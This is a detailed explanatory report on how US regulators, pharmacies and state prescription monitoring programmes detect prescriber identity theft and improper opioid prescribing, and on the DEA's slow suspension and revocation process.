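If the thief has used the doctor's own account, they must shut off her access immediately. She can then use the software to list every prescription issued under her name in the past two years, sort the list by patient, and compare it with her charts. The software must also send her a list every month. The rule doesn't require her to read it, but a doctor who does may spot a theft before a pharmacist calls.

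If the thief has opened an account with a different software company, as Washington's group did, the real practitioner's own monthly list will look normal. The other company has to send its list to "the practitioner", which in practice means the impostor. The real practitioner will need to find the false prescriptions through the pharmacies that filled them and the state monitoring programmes.

She then has to convince an investigator that she didn't sign, although the DEA designed the system to make it hard for doctors to disown what they had signed. The DEA noted that a forged paper prescription contains physical evidence of who wrote it, which can clear the doctor, but a forged electronic one contains no such evidence. The software's log must record the time, the type of event, the person and whether the action succeeded, but it need not record where the person was or which computer they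 used. Her best evidence will probably come from outside the log, such as patients who don't exist, a phone company's record of the day she lost her number, or a copy of a driving licence with her name and a stranger's face.

The rule is fairly lenient toward a doctor who reports quickly. If she loses her code device and doesn't report it, the DEA may hold her responsible for whatever a thief prescribes with it. But the DEA may also suspend or revoke her registration for failing to keep the device secure, so a doctor who had been lending hers to the receptionist would have a reason not to report its theft, even though the DEA most needs reports from doctors like her. The rule also has no procedure for removing the false prescriptions from a doctor's record once everyone agrees that they are false.

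A doctor whose identity is stolen may have to clear her name more than once, because she can't easily change her name or medical school, whereas a clinic can replace a stolen code device within days. Angela Boston, a former doctor, misused a St Louis doctor's identity to obtain controlled drugs. In April 2023 she used the same identity, with forged diplomas and a forged Missouri licence, to apply for a medical job with the Choctaw Nation's health service in Oklahoma. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in St Louis, the victim herself discovered that Boston had been applying for jobs elsewhere in her name. HHS-OIG's *Former Doctor Sentenced for Stealing Identity to Apply for Medical Jobs* (2026) reports that Boston was sentenced to ten months in prison.

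### Where thieves get through

Enrolment looks like the most serious weakness, because an impostor who opens the account controls all the later checks. It may also be the cheapest to fix. The rule doesn't require anyone to write to a doctor at her DEA-registered address when a new account starts using her number. Such a letter would probably have alerted many of Washington's victims.

A thief who gets into a doctor's account can do serious damage in an afternoon by signing fraudulent prescriptions. Software companies could limit this by pausing any account that signs faster than a person can read and calling the doctor, preferably on a different phone from the one she uses to approve prescriptions.

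The pharmacy is the last chance to stop a false prescription, but the pharmacist has little evidence that it is false. When someone has stolen a doctor's identity, the doctor is real, her registration is current, her number passes the arithmetic check and a data field marks the prescription as signed by her. Magarian's group sent prescriptions to both large chains and small independent pharmacies, which filled thousands of them.

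A forger can also avoid the electronic controls by using paper prescriptions, which the DEA left valid when it added the electronic option. DEA's *Indictment Charges 9 Individuals With Obtaining Oxycodone In Fraudulent Prescription Scheme* (2015) describes a Connecticut group accused of forging prescriptions with the details of more than 50 doctors and other medical professionals. Paper forgery continues, and Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Prescription Alert* (2026) warned in August of an organised group presenting computer-printed oxycodone prescriptions at grocery-store pharmacies in six cities.

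Most of the warning signs in the Ohio alert concern the customer, not the doctor. The patient has never used the pharmacy before and has no history in the state's monitoring database, someone else collects the tablets, and the payment is in cash. Any of these can be innocent. For example, a man who has just broken his wrist may well be new to the pharmacy and send his sister. A careful pharmacist would call the prescriber, using a number from a source other than the prescription, but she sees only the prescriptions that reach her own counter.

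## Watching the pattern of prescriptions

Finding out what a patient has collected elsewhere, or how much a doctor prescribes overall, requires combining records from many pharmacies. States do this with prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs). According to the *PDMP Administrators' Orientation Guide* (2024), a handbook from the federally funded training centre PDMP TTAC, New York made doctors use numbered state forms for certain quantities of heroin, cocaine and other drugs in 1918. Pharmacies had to send a copy to the health department within 24 hours. New York dropped the scheme after three years, but California has run one continuously since 1939, and all fifty states now have one.

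### From the pharmacy to the database

If Mr Pruitt's pharmacy were in Virginia, the Code of Virginia's *Prescription Monitoring Program* would require it to report his name, address and date of birth, the drug, the quantity, the date and how he paid. The pharmacy would also have to send identifying numbers for itself and Dr Lindqvist. The records come from the pharmacy, so a dishonest doctor can't keep her prescriptions out of the database by not reporting them.

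The pharmacy must report a sale within 24 hours or by its next business day, whichever is later, so a sale on Friday afternoon may not appear until Monday. Most pharmacies upload their sales in batches, and by late 2024 only four states collected any of them in real time. Faster reporting is possible, since Ohio makes medical marijuana dispensaries report within five minutes of a sale, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report*.

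Software checks each batch for errors such as a blank surname or an impossible date of birth. According to PDMP TTAC, many programmes reject a whole file, including the good records, if more than 10% of its records have errors serious enough to stop them loading. A day's sales can then be missing until someone at the pharmacy corrects the file.

The programme must next work out which records belong to the same person. This is fairly easy for prescribers because each record carries a prescriber number, although one doctor may have several. Matching patients is harder because Virginia's list of required fields doesn't include a patient number, so the programme has to rely on names, dates of birth and addresses. Daniel Pruitt of Elm Street and Dan Pruitt of Oak Avenue may be one man who has moved house, or two men. If the software wrongly merges their records, an innocent patient seems to be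 collecting opioids from two doctors, while wrongly separating them makes a man who really is doing that look like two ordinary patients.

Patients also cross state lines. Linking fifty databases directly would take 1,225 connections, so states use two data-sharing hubs, RxCheck and PMP InterConnect. RxCheck's *RxConsole User Guide* explains that a state needs only one connection to the hub to share data with every other participating state. The hub passes along a report when an authorised person or agency asks for one, but it isn't a PDMP itself. This works well for a doctor with a patient in front of her, but less well for spotting a prescriber who writes a modest number of prescriptions in each of five states, because nobody may think to request a report.

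In Virginia, doctors may look up their own patients, and pharmacists may look up people whose prescriptions they are checking. Both can delegate this to staff. Licensing boards and police can obtain records for specific investigations, and researchers can get them with the names removed. A prescriber can also ask for a list of the prescriptions pharmacies have reported under her own number, which would help a doctor whose identity someone had stolen.

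Once the records are in one place, an investigator can use them as evidence for a sanction, and a doctor can use them to learn about a patient. The doctor may also prescribe more carefully simply because she knows someone could be looking.

### The busiest prescriber may be innocent

Suppose Dr Lindqvist's town has five other family doctors, and an analyst lists the opioids that pharmacies dispensed on their prescriptions over three months. Doses are in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine that has the same strength as the opioid dispensed.

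| Doctor | Opioid prescriptions | Patients | Average daily dose (MME) | Prescriptions paid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | 38 | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Chen | 44 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| Dietz | 46 | 9 | 210 | 41 |
| Farrow | 50 | 26 | 25 | 4 |
| Moss | 57 | 29 | 30 | 3 |
| Lindqvist | 150 | 77 | 33 | 9 |

Dr Lindqvist wrote more than three times the median number of prescriptions among her colleagues because she has more patients. She wrote about two per patient, as nearly everyone else did, and her doses are ordinary. Her larger patient list fits her explanation that she took on a retired colleague's patients.

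Dr Dietz wrote the median number of prescriptions, so a ranking by count would never flag him. But his prescriptions went to only nine people, at about seven times the usual dose, and almost all of them paid in cash. He may still have a good explanation, since people dying of cancer at home can need very large doses. The database contains no diagnoses, so an investigator would have to read his charts.

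A ranking also puts somebody at the top even when everyone on it is blameless. It would be especially useless for an AI agent that prescribed for a whole state, because the agent would come first every month no matter how well it did its job. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide where to set it.

Virginia uses both methods. The Virginia Department of Health Professions' *Report on All Prescription Monitoring Options* (2025) lists its triggers, which include ranking among the top opioid prescribers, having one patient on 2,000 MME a day, and having 25 patients on 500. These doses are far above 50, the level at which doctors should think carefully before going further under federal guidance. Dr Dietz, with an average of 210, would probably not meet any of the triggers.

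Between 2016 and September 2025, the department's enforcement division reviewed 94 cases that came out of this process. It took no action on 31 and opened full investigations into the other 63, which involved 40 prescribers and 23 dispensers. They ended as follows:

- 26 found no violation.
- 14 closed without a firm conclusion.
- 12 led to an advisory letter.
- 11 found a violation, and in nine of these the licensing board imposed a sanction.

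Finding a violation in about one investigation in six is respectable for a method of choosing whom to investigate, but that rate is far too low to justify automatic suspension. If Virginia had suspended everyone it investigated, it would have suspended nearly five people without a proven violation for every person with one.

These figures can't show how many bad prescribers the triggers missed, because the department doesn't report investigating a random sample of prescribers who set off no triggers. Ten reviews a year is also few for a programme to which pharmacies report nearly 1.4 million prescriptions each month. The state created an analyst post in 2018, eliminated it in 2022 and restored it in 2024, so for part of the decade it was short of people to look at the data.

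The database also records who consults it. Thirteen of the 40 prescriber investigations began because someone who prescribed a lot of opioids had hardly ever checked patients' histories. This is useful evidence because a doctor who never checks those histories will find it hard to argue that her patients deceived her.

### Telling doctors what they don't know

Dr Roneet Lev, who ran an emergency department in San Diego, once prescribed 15 opioid pills to a patient with a broken eye socket. According to the Associated Press' *Doctors nudged by overdose letter prescribe fewer* (2018), she didn't know that the patient had received 300 painkillers the day before on another doctor's prescription. A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) could warn a doctor in her position if she checks it and the other pharmacy has already reported the sale.

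For years, most doctors didn't check prescription monitoring databases. In the first year of Florida's voluntary programme, fewer than one in ten doctors created a login. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports both figures and examines whether the searches did any good.

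The economists used Medicare drug insurance claims from 2007 to 2013. Ten states began to require checks in that period, and the economists compared the change in opioid use there with the change in other states. Programmes without a requirement had no measurable effect. Where states required checks, the share of people getting opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%. The use of statins and antidepressants, which people rarely seek from several doctors, didn't change, so a general improvement in care probably doesn't explain the result.

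Other results were less encouraging. Residents of states with a requirement got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. Opioid poisonings fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

In *Hassle Costs versus Information*, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) attribute most of the fall in prescribing to the bother of logging in rather than to the information doctors found. They studied patients leaving emergency departments in Kentucky, which introduced a strict search requirement in 2012. Prescriptions fell even among patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months, although a search would give the doctor no reason to refuse them.

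Prescriptions fell further among patients who had recently taken opioids than among new patients, and the economists attributed the extra fall to information. Suppose prescribing for back pain fell by four percentage points among new patients and by six among the rest. Hassle would account for four of the six points and information for two. This assumes that logging in bothers a doctor equally for both groups. Across all diagnoses, hassle explained 69% of the fall and information 31%. Some of that 69% may be deterrence, since having to log in reminds a doctor that the state keeps records.

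The hassle did some good. Doctors kept prescribing opioids to new patients with fractures but cut back sharply for complaints such as low back pain, for which opioids are usually a poor choice. They apparently took the trouble when they thought the patient needed the drug.

States have since been removing the hassle by building the search into doctors' record systems. More than 95% of Ohio prescribers now reach the database this way. Virginia's programme received over 69 million requests for patient histories in a year, roughly four for every prescription that pharmacies reported, which suggests that software makes many of them whether or not anyone reads the results. An AI agent could run the search in a moment, so requiring the search would provide the information without the hassle that caused most of the effect in Kentucky.

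Later studies also suggest that a requirement alone may not achieve much. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest requirements reduced prescribing after emergency visits. In *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*, Constantin, Waljee and colleagues (2025) used data on 597,455 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or over to compare 21 states that introduced requirements in 2017 and 2018 with ten that didn't. They found no significant change in the share of patients who went home with opioids, the average size of the prescriptions or the rate of harm within 30 days. Surgeons may see little risk that a patient recovering from an operation is collecting opioids from several doctors.

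Some doctors also ignore the rule. *Examining Statewide Opioid Prescribing Limits and Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Mandates* (Hoppe, Tolle and colleagues, 2025) found that in Colorado the compulsory check took place for only 13.1% of second opioid prescriptions. All fifty states now require checks in at least some circumstances, and the DEA's new telemedicine rule adds monitoring requirements for remote prescribing, according to *DEA final rule creates long-awaited special registration for telemedicine prescribing* (Landi, 2026).

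### Letters that inform and letters that warn

Two randomised trials come closer to testing whether doctors behave differently when they know that someone is watching. The first, *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient's Fatal Overdose* (Doctor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), covered 861 clinicians in San Diego County. Each had prescribed opioids to at least one of 170 people who later died of an overdose involving prescription drugs. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received a letter from the county medical examiner telling them about the death. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, the letter was supportive and included advice on safe prescribing. Over the next three months, the clinicians who got it prescribed 9.7% less than those who didn't.

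It isn't clear why the letter reduced prescribing. In NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior*, the study's lead author, Jason Doctor, says the letter shows doctors a harm they would otherwise not see. The research paper offers another explanation, which Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018) quotes: "Clinicians may prescribe with greater care when they perceive they are being watched". A letter from a county official about a patient's death could easily have both effects.

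The warning was more explicit in the second trial, which concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe to older people without good evidence that it helps. Researchers sent letters to the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most of it in Medicare. Half received a placebo letter, while the rest received up to three letters saying that they prescribed far more than their peers and were under review. *Reducing Inappropriate Prescribing* (Sacarny, 2018) reports that prescribing fell by 11.1% over nine months and 15.6% over two years, and fell most for patients with the weakest reasons to take the drug. The federal evaluation office OES, which helped run the trial, detected no harm to patients.

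These effects were larger than those of earlier large-scale attempts to change doctors' behaviour. The eHealth Initiative's *Reducing Overprescribing Through Peer Comparison Letters* (2018) suggests that the mention of a review may be the reason. That seems plausible, but the letters also told doctors how they compared with their peers, which could explain the effects too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to send half the doctors the comparison alone and the other half the same comparison with the warning of a review.

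Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that doctors prescribe less when an official writes to them about their own prescribing. If an AI agent were prescribing, the letter would have to go to a person or company with a licence or a reputation to lose.

### Patients who lose their supply

Monitoring can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A doctor who sees from the record that a patient has taken opioids for years may refuse to keep prescribing them, and the patient may then buy something more dangerous on the street. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review of policies for reducing opioid use, cites research linking prescription drug monitoring programs to more heroin overdoses, and warns of undertreated pain and strained trust between patients and doctors.

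The most worrying recent figures come from *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025), which compared overdose deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, adjusting for other state policies and for local conditions such as poverty. Compulsory checks were associated with 15% more deaths from opioids of all kinds. The increase was 14% among white people, 23% among Black people and 32% among Hispanic people. Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone did not clearly change overall, but they rose among Black and Hispanic people.

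It is hard to tell how much of this the laws caused. Illicit fentanyl spread across the country in the same years, and overdose deaths doubled. States where the crisis was getting worse may also have been quicker to pass such laws, and adjusting for local conditions can't fully correct for that. Some earlier studies found that compulsory checks reduced deaths from prescription opioids, and others found no change.

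Defenders of the laws can point out that new patients with fractures in Kentucky still got their opioids, but the worry is about people who already depend on the drugs, and their prescriptions fell the most. Alpert and colleagues found that these patients were slightly less likely to be long-term users a year later. The study had no measure of pain, so it couldn't show whether the patients were better off.

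A programme can at least help clinicians respond to a worrying search result with something other than a refusal. Since 2024, Ohio's database has alerted clinicians when a patient has survived an overdose, and in 2025 the state added a notice about patients who may be dropping out of addiction treatment.

Some doctors stop prescribing opioids altogether once checks become compulsory. Alpert and colleagues cite an earlier study of Kentucky's own records, which found this among some doctors who rarely prescribed them. PDMP TTAC's guide dismisses talk of a chilling effect as an "old mantra", but the evidence contradicts it, and the centre exists to support these programmes. Losing these prescribers may not matter to some patients, but a patient in a small town with one doctor could face a long drive. States can reduce the effect by advising prescribers before punishing them. The West Virginia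 Board of Pharmacy (2026), for example, uses its data to decide where to focus a team that visits prescribers to advise them.

### Privacy and police access

A PDMP holds sensitive records about millions of people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court upheld New York's programme against a legal challenge on these grounds. The court ruled that the state could collect the information under its general power to protect the public, and that doing so didn't violate patients' constitutional rights.

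That decision settled whether a state may collect the records, but people still disagree about who should see them. Virginia's law gives patients some protection. Nobody can obtain the records for a civil lawsuit, and disclosing them improperly is a crime. To see the records, a police officer must have completed a course on drug diversion and be working on a specific investigation. The statute doesn't mention a warrant, however, so an officer can apparently see a patient's history of anxiety drugs or painkillers without first persuading a judge. About 86,000 prescribers and dispensers are also registered to use the system, and limits on police access do little to protect a patient from a curious neighbour who works at the clinic.

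Watching prescribers requires less personal information than this. An analyst could compare Dr Lindqvist with Dr Dietz without knowing any patient's name. A state could replace patients' names with codes for routine analysis and release the names only when it opened an investigation. Doctors would still need named records to treat people, but the police would have less reason to search those records.

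### Drugs that leave no record

Early PDMPs covered only Schedule II drugs, and people looking for drugs to misuse or sell soon turned to those in the other schedules. In 1995 Nevada became the first state to require its programme to cover Schedules II to V. Ohio now also tracks gabapentin, a nerve-pain drug that isn't a federally controlled substance. Each addition closes one gap but puts more patients in the database, and doctors can still switch to a drug that isn't tracked. In Kentucky, prescriptions for other kinds of painkillers rose when opioid prescriptions fell.

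Reporting requirements also depend on where a patient receives the drug. Virginia doesn't require reports of drugs given to hospital inpatients, and until July 2026 it exempted clinics that treat addiction with drugs such as methadone. Before then, a doctor could have checked the database, found no record of a patient's daily methadone, and prescribed another opioid.

Most prescriptions are for drugs that PDMPs don't cover. The quetiapine researchers had to use Medicare claims because quetiapine isn't a controlled substance. To monitor an AI agent that prescribed only blood-pressure tablets, a regulator would need insurance claims, pharmacy records or a log of the agent's actions.

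## Suspending and revoking a registration

Suppose an investigator visits Dr Dietz, the invented doctor whose nine opioid patients were on about seven times the usual dose, and finds no charts to explain the doses. Dr Dietz can still prescribe oxycodone that afternoon, because the decision to cancel a registration belongs to the head of the DEA, the Administrator, and not to the investigator.

Section 824 of title 21 of the U.S. Code gives five grounds for suspending or revoking a registration, according to *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General:

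- The registrant materially falsified an application for registration.
- A court convicted the registrant of a felony involving controlled substances.
- A state suspended, revoked or denied the registrant's licence.
- The registrant did something that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest.
- The government excluded the registrant from Medicare or Medicaid.

Dr Dietz's case would depend on the public interest. To assess it, the DEA weighs the same five factors it considers for a new applicant. It doesn't have to count how many factors favour each side, and a finding on one can be enough to decide the case.

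Loss of a state licence is much easier to prove. The DEA (2025) revoked the registration of Antony Vanbang, a Colorado doctor, after establishing that he no longer had a licence to practise medicine there. But even then revocation isn't automatic. Someone at the DEA has to notice the loss, serve the papers and get the Administrator's signature. Until the Administrator signs, the doctor's registration looks valid, although he breaks the law if he uses it.

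### From the first order to the last

The DEA normally starts with an order to show cause, which sets out the allegations and proposes a penalty. The registrant can reply with a corrective action plan, a right that the DEA mentions in its orders. An order to show cause doesn't stop anyone from prescribing. The case then goes like this:

1. The registrant has 30 days to ask for a hearing. If he misses the deadline without good cause, the DEA treats its factual allegations as admitted, and the Administrator decides the case on the papers.
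2. If he asks in time, an administrative law judge takes the case. DEA's *Administrative Law Judges* describes these judges as independent and impartial, though they work inside the agency. Both sides tell the judge which witnesses and documents they will use.
3. The judge holds the hearing, in person or by video, and writes a recommended decision.
4. Each side has 20 days to object. The judge's office then sends the record to the Administrator.
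5. The Administrator adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation and publishes a final order in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Recent orders took effect about a month after publication.
6. The registrant can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The court must accept the DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, but it can set the order aside if the agency acted unreasonably or broke its own rules.

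The DEA Administrator doesn't have to follow the judge's recommendation. In DEA's *Abdul Naushad, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2024), the doctor argued that there was nothing to revoke because his registration had expired before the case began. The chief judge agreed and recommended dismissal, but the Administrator revoked the registration. If the Administrator couldn't revoke expired registrations, a doctor in trouble could let his registration lapse, avoid any finding against him and apply again later with a clean record.

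Once the DEA has proved its case, the registrant has to show that he can still be trusted. The agency expects him to accept responsibility unequivocally. This is difficult for a registrant who thinks the allegations are partly wrong, because he appears less remorseful the more of them he disputes.

### Stopping someone at once

An immediate suspension order accompanies the order to show cause. Under the statute, the danger is imminent only if there is a substantial likelihood that, without the suspension, someone will soon die, suffer serious harm or abuse a controlled drug. The suspension lasts until the case is over, including any appeal, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court lifts it.

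The DEA suspended Dawn Evert, a nurse practitioner in Colorado, in this way on 25 February 2025. It alleged that she had prescribed opioids and other controlled drugs to four patients without proper examinations. One of the four, an undercover officer, told her about getting "blues", a street name for oxycodone pills, from a friend. She prescribed the officer 21 oxycodone tablets. The officer got two more prescriptions by phoning the office and asking whoever answered.

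Jason VanShaar, a Utah doctor, received his suspension order in May 2025. The DEA (2026) found that he had issued at least 288 improper prescriptions to four patients over about four years. Neither he nor Evert asked for a hearing, so the allegations went unchallenged. The Administrator signed Evert's final order in October 2025 and VanShaar's in January 2026.

Both had to stop as soon as they received their orders, but an "immediate" suspension can come long after the misconduct begins. Evert wrote the officer's first oxycodone prescription in October 2023, nearly seventeen months before the DEA suspended her, and she kept prescribing improperly to other patients until November 2024. The DEA needed time to gather records and have a medical expert review them, and a rushed case might have failed. Even so, seventeen months is a long time to let a prescriber who poses an imminent danger keep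 practicing.

Voluntary surrender is even quicker. A registrant signs a form giving up the registration, and nobody has to prove anything. Investigators avoid a long case and the registrant avoids a published finding, though a doctor may feel pressured to sign when investigators come to his office.

Surrender isn't necessarily permanent. Mark Huff, another Utah doctor, surrendered his registration in November 2013, after the state suspended his medical licence in a case that began with his fentanyl use. He later obtained a new registration with a new number. When he asked to move it to Georgia in January 2024, the ten-year-old record of his surrender and suspension prompted a review. The DEA concluded that he had misled its investigators about a more recent episode of fentanyl abuse, and it revoked the new registration.

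### What happens at the pharmacy

Publishing a revocation order in the Federal Register doesn't automatically disable the registration number. Evert's revoked number, which the DEA printed in its order, still passes the arithmetic check that pharmacy computers use. The revocation stops a prescription only if someone learns of it and refuses the prescription.

The federal rule on "corresponding responsibility" gives a pharmacist a legal reason to refuse a prescription. The DEA has long held that she breaks this rule if she fills a prescription that she knows, or has reason to know, is invalid. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected that reading in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*. Judge Don Willett wrote that the pharmacist must actually know the prescription is invalid.

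In this case, the DEA had revoked the registration of a small Louisiana pharmacy after finding that it filled prescriptions despite warning signs, such as risky drug combinations and patients who paid cash. The owner, Laura Neumann, testified that she had asked about the prescriptions and received good explanations, but she had written few of them down. Some of the prescriptions came from her father, a doctor. The agency's judge found her "guarded and not forthcoming".

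The appeals court accepted that the DEA has wide power to revoke registrations, but found that it had misapplied the rule. The DEA had never established that the prescriptions were invalid when the doctors wrote them, and it had read the word "knowingly" too broadly. Willett borrowed an example from the Supreme Court: if a child knowingly takes his sibling's toy, we assume he knows whose toy it is. In the same way, a pharmacist knowingly fills an invalid prescription only if he knows it is invalid. The court threw out the revocation and sent the case back to the agency.

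The ruling applies only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, but it weakens the incentive for pharmacists there to check doctors' registrations. A pharmacist who never looks up a doctor's registration now has a better defence if the DEA had revoked it. That defence may still fail, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and a separate federal rule requires pharmacists to work within the usual course of their profession.

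A pharmacist can check a doctor's registration number on the DEA's website, or her software can compare it with a copy of the register. If the copy is a week old, it will still show doctors suspended during that week as valid. Credentials for AI agents would have the same problem.

The clinic's prescribing software is a second barrier. The DEA's rule on electronic prescriptions requires the people who manage access to withdraw a doctor's permission to sign on the day they discover she has lost her registration. This should work well in a large clinic, but a doctor who practises alone would have to withdraw her own permission.

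Two federal databases work more slowly. The inspector general of the federal health department keeps a public list of people excluded from federal health programmes. Medicare and Medicaid won't pay for anything an excluded doctor prescribes, including blood-pressure tablets, so exclusion can hurt a doctor more than losing a DEA registration. But it has little effect on prescriptions for patients who pay cash, as nearly all of Dr Dietz's did. Losing a DEA registration doesn't by itself put a doctor on the list.

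The National Practitioner Data Bank collects reports of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, including the loss of a DEA registration. Hospitals must consult it when a doctor applies to join the staff and every two years after that, so it works well for warning a doctor's next employer. State boards can use it too, but the public can't. It isn't designed for pharmacists to check before filling a prescription, so it does almost nothing to stop a doctor who has just lost a registration from prescribing.

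A doctor who loses one permission may keep others:

| What the doctor loses | Oxycodone | Antibiotics | Medicare payment for her prescriptions | NPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | May not prescribe | May prescribe while the state licence lasts | Continues for other drugs unless CMS also acts | Keeps it |
| State licence | May not prescribe in that state | May not prescribe in that state | None for prescriptions she may not write | Keeps it |
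| Right to take part in federal health programmes | May prescribe until the DEA or the state acts | May prescribe until the state acts | None | Keeps it |

Even a disgraced doctor keeps her NPI, which is useful because a DEA number can change. Huff's DEA number changed when he obtained his second registration, and an investigator who searched only for the new number would have missed his earlier surrender.

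### Years of delay

No law sets a deadline for deciding these cases. In 2006, the DEA set itself a goal of 180 days for immediate suspensions, mainly because a federal court had found that it violated a suspended registrant's right to due process by not holding a timely hearing. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that immediate suspension cases took an average of 647 days in 2008 and still took 459 days in 2012.

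The Administrator's office also caused delays after hearings. It took an average of 203 days to issue a decision after receiving a judge's recommendation, which alone exceeded the 180 days. In cases with no judge, a decision took an average of 281 days even in the last year the inspectors studied. Registrants caused some delays too. In one case that lasted more than four years, the judge granted the registrant 19 extensions.

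Most cases never reached a final decision, and many of these ended in settlements. The DEA began 505 cases in those five years and issued 178 final decisions, some of them in cases from earlier years.

The inspectors made three recommendations for speeding up the process, and the DEA was already hiring more staff. Four years later, the DEA began its case against Morris & Dickson, a drug distributor in Louisiana. According to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the agency alleged that the company had shipped about 12,000 unusually large orders of the opioids oxycodone and hydrocodone between 2014 and 2018. The company had reported three suspicious orders in that time.

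The DEA suspended the company's registrations on 2 May 2018. The company obtained a temporary court order blocking the suspension, and the agency withdrew the suspension on 18 May. A judge heard the case a year later and made a recommendation in August 2019. The Administrator's office had the full record by that November but didn't publish a decision until May 2023, when it found that the company could no longer be trusted with its registrations. The company could keep selling controlled drugs for the five years between the withdrawal and the decision.

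Other cases show how much the delay varies. Grace Joanita, a nurse practitioner in Ohio, allegedly falsified a renewal application. The DEA sent her an order to show cause in February 2023 and published its decision in October 2025. Fares Rabadi, a California doctor, kept poor records of the high doses he prescribed and told the judge he relied on his "photographic memory". Pharmacy Place, in Houston, defended itself in writing and never had a hearing.

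| Registrant | Suspended at once? | First order | Decision published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanShaar | Yes | May 2025 | January 2026 | 8 |
| Evert | Yes | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Rabadi | Yes | March 2020 | May 2022 | 26 |
| Joanita | No | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| Pharmacy Place | Yes | November 2021 | October 2025 | 47 |
| Morris & Dickson | For 16 days at most | May 2018 | May 2023 | 61 |

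Among the registrants the DEA suspended, Pharmacy Place waited longest for a decision. The judge closed the proceedings in January 2022, and the agency's lawyers then took twenty months to ask the Administrator for a decision. The Administrator's office took another two years to publish one.

### The missing judges

A registrant who contests a case needs an administrative law judge to hear it, and in August 2025 the DEA had none left. It had three in January of that year, according to *Oyez, Oyez, Oyez! Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025). By the summer only the chief judge, John Mulrooney, was left. In *Notice to the Parties*, Mulrooney (2025) announced that he would retire on 1 August and that nobody would remain to hear the agency's pending enforcement cases. He postponed the hearings indefinitely.

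The judges left during a dispute about whether their job protections were constitutional, though it isn't clear that they left because of it. A DEA judge can be removed only for good cause, by a board whose own members have similar protection. Critics argue that these two layers keep the president from controlling officials who exercise executive power. Defenders worry that judges would hesitate to rule against an agency that could fire them at will.

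In *Fares Jeries Rabadi, M.D. v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration*, published by FindLaw, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld DEA judges' protections from dismissal in November 2024. It reasoned that the judges only decide cases and don't make policy, that Congress doesn't require the DEA to use them, and that the Administrator, whom the president can presumably dismiss at any time, reviews every recommendation afresh. The Fifth Circuit had ruled the other way in 2022 about judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but those judges' decisions could become final without review.

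In February 2025 the Justice Department sided with the critics and announced that it would no longer defend the protections in court. This did little to help a company that wanted to grow marijuana for research, as Hull (2025) describes in *Court Rejects Challenge to DEA ALJ Hearing Authority Over Removal Power*. The company asked a federal court in Rhode Island to stop its DEA hearing, arguing that the judge was too hard to remove. The court dismissed the case because the judge had authority to hold the hearing even if the protection was unconstitutional, and the company hadn't shown that the protection would affect the result.

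Having no judges to hear cases mattered far more to registrants than the constitutional argument did. In theory, the Administrator might have heard the cases instead. Mulrooney read the statute as requiring a judge, while the Ninth Circuit had read it as letting the agency itself preside. But the DEA's own regulations call for a judge, so the agency would have had to change them first.

The Administrator could still decide cases that didn't need a new hearing, including Evert's and VanShaar's. In one contested case, the judge had issued a recommendation in June 2025, and the DEA published its final order the following February. So the shortage mainly hurt people who wanted to defend themselves. A doctor under an immediate suspension couldn't prescribe controlled drugs or get a hearing. A doctor who had received only an order to show cause could request a hearing and keep prescribing while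 waiting for a judge.

By June 2026 the DEA had a judge again. Its *Preliminary Order* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the legal status of marijuana for that month, and Filter's *DEA Judge Sets Schedule for New Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) identifies the judge as Derek Julius, the new chief judge. The DEA was also advertising for another judge in *Administrative Law Judge*, a notice for a job that includes revocation cases. Contested cases therefore go to Julius and anyone hired since, while uncontested ones go straight to the Administrator. It is unclear whether the postponed hearings for doctors and pharmacies have restarted.

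### Who should bear the delay

When a case takes years, either the public or the registrant has to live with the uncertainty. Morris & Dickson could keep selling opioids for five years after the DEA first called the company dangerous. Pharmacy Place spent almost four years under suspension without a final decision. Even if its defence had been good, winning in 2025 would have done very little for a business that had lost its controlled-drug sales in 2021.

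The DEA also makes mistakes, so it can't skip the hearing. Its original case against Morris & Dickson counted too many orders as unusually large because someone had measured from the median order size instead of the 75th percentile. The company's expert found the error, and the company still lost, but a smaller registrant with a weaker case against it might have lost its livelihood over the same mistake.

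The delay is harder to justify when nobody disputes the facts. On 29 April 2025 the agency's lawyers asked the Administrator to decide Evert's case, and he signed the order on 9 October, more than five months later. Nobody requested a hearing, called a witness or filed a defence in that time. Deciding such cases in a month would not deprive the registrant of anything.

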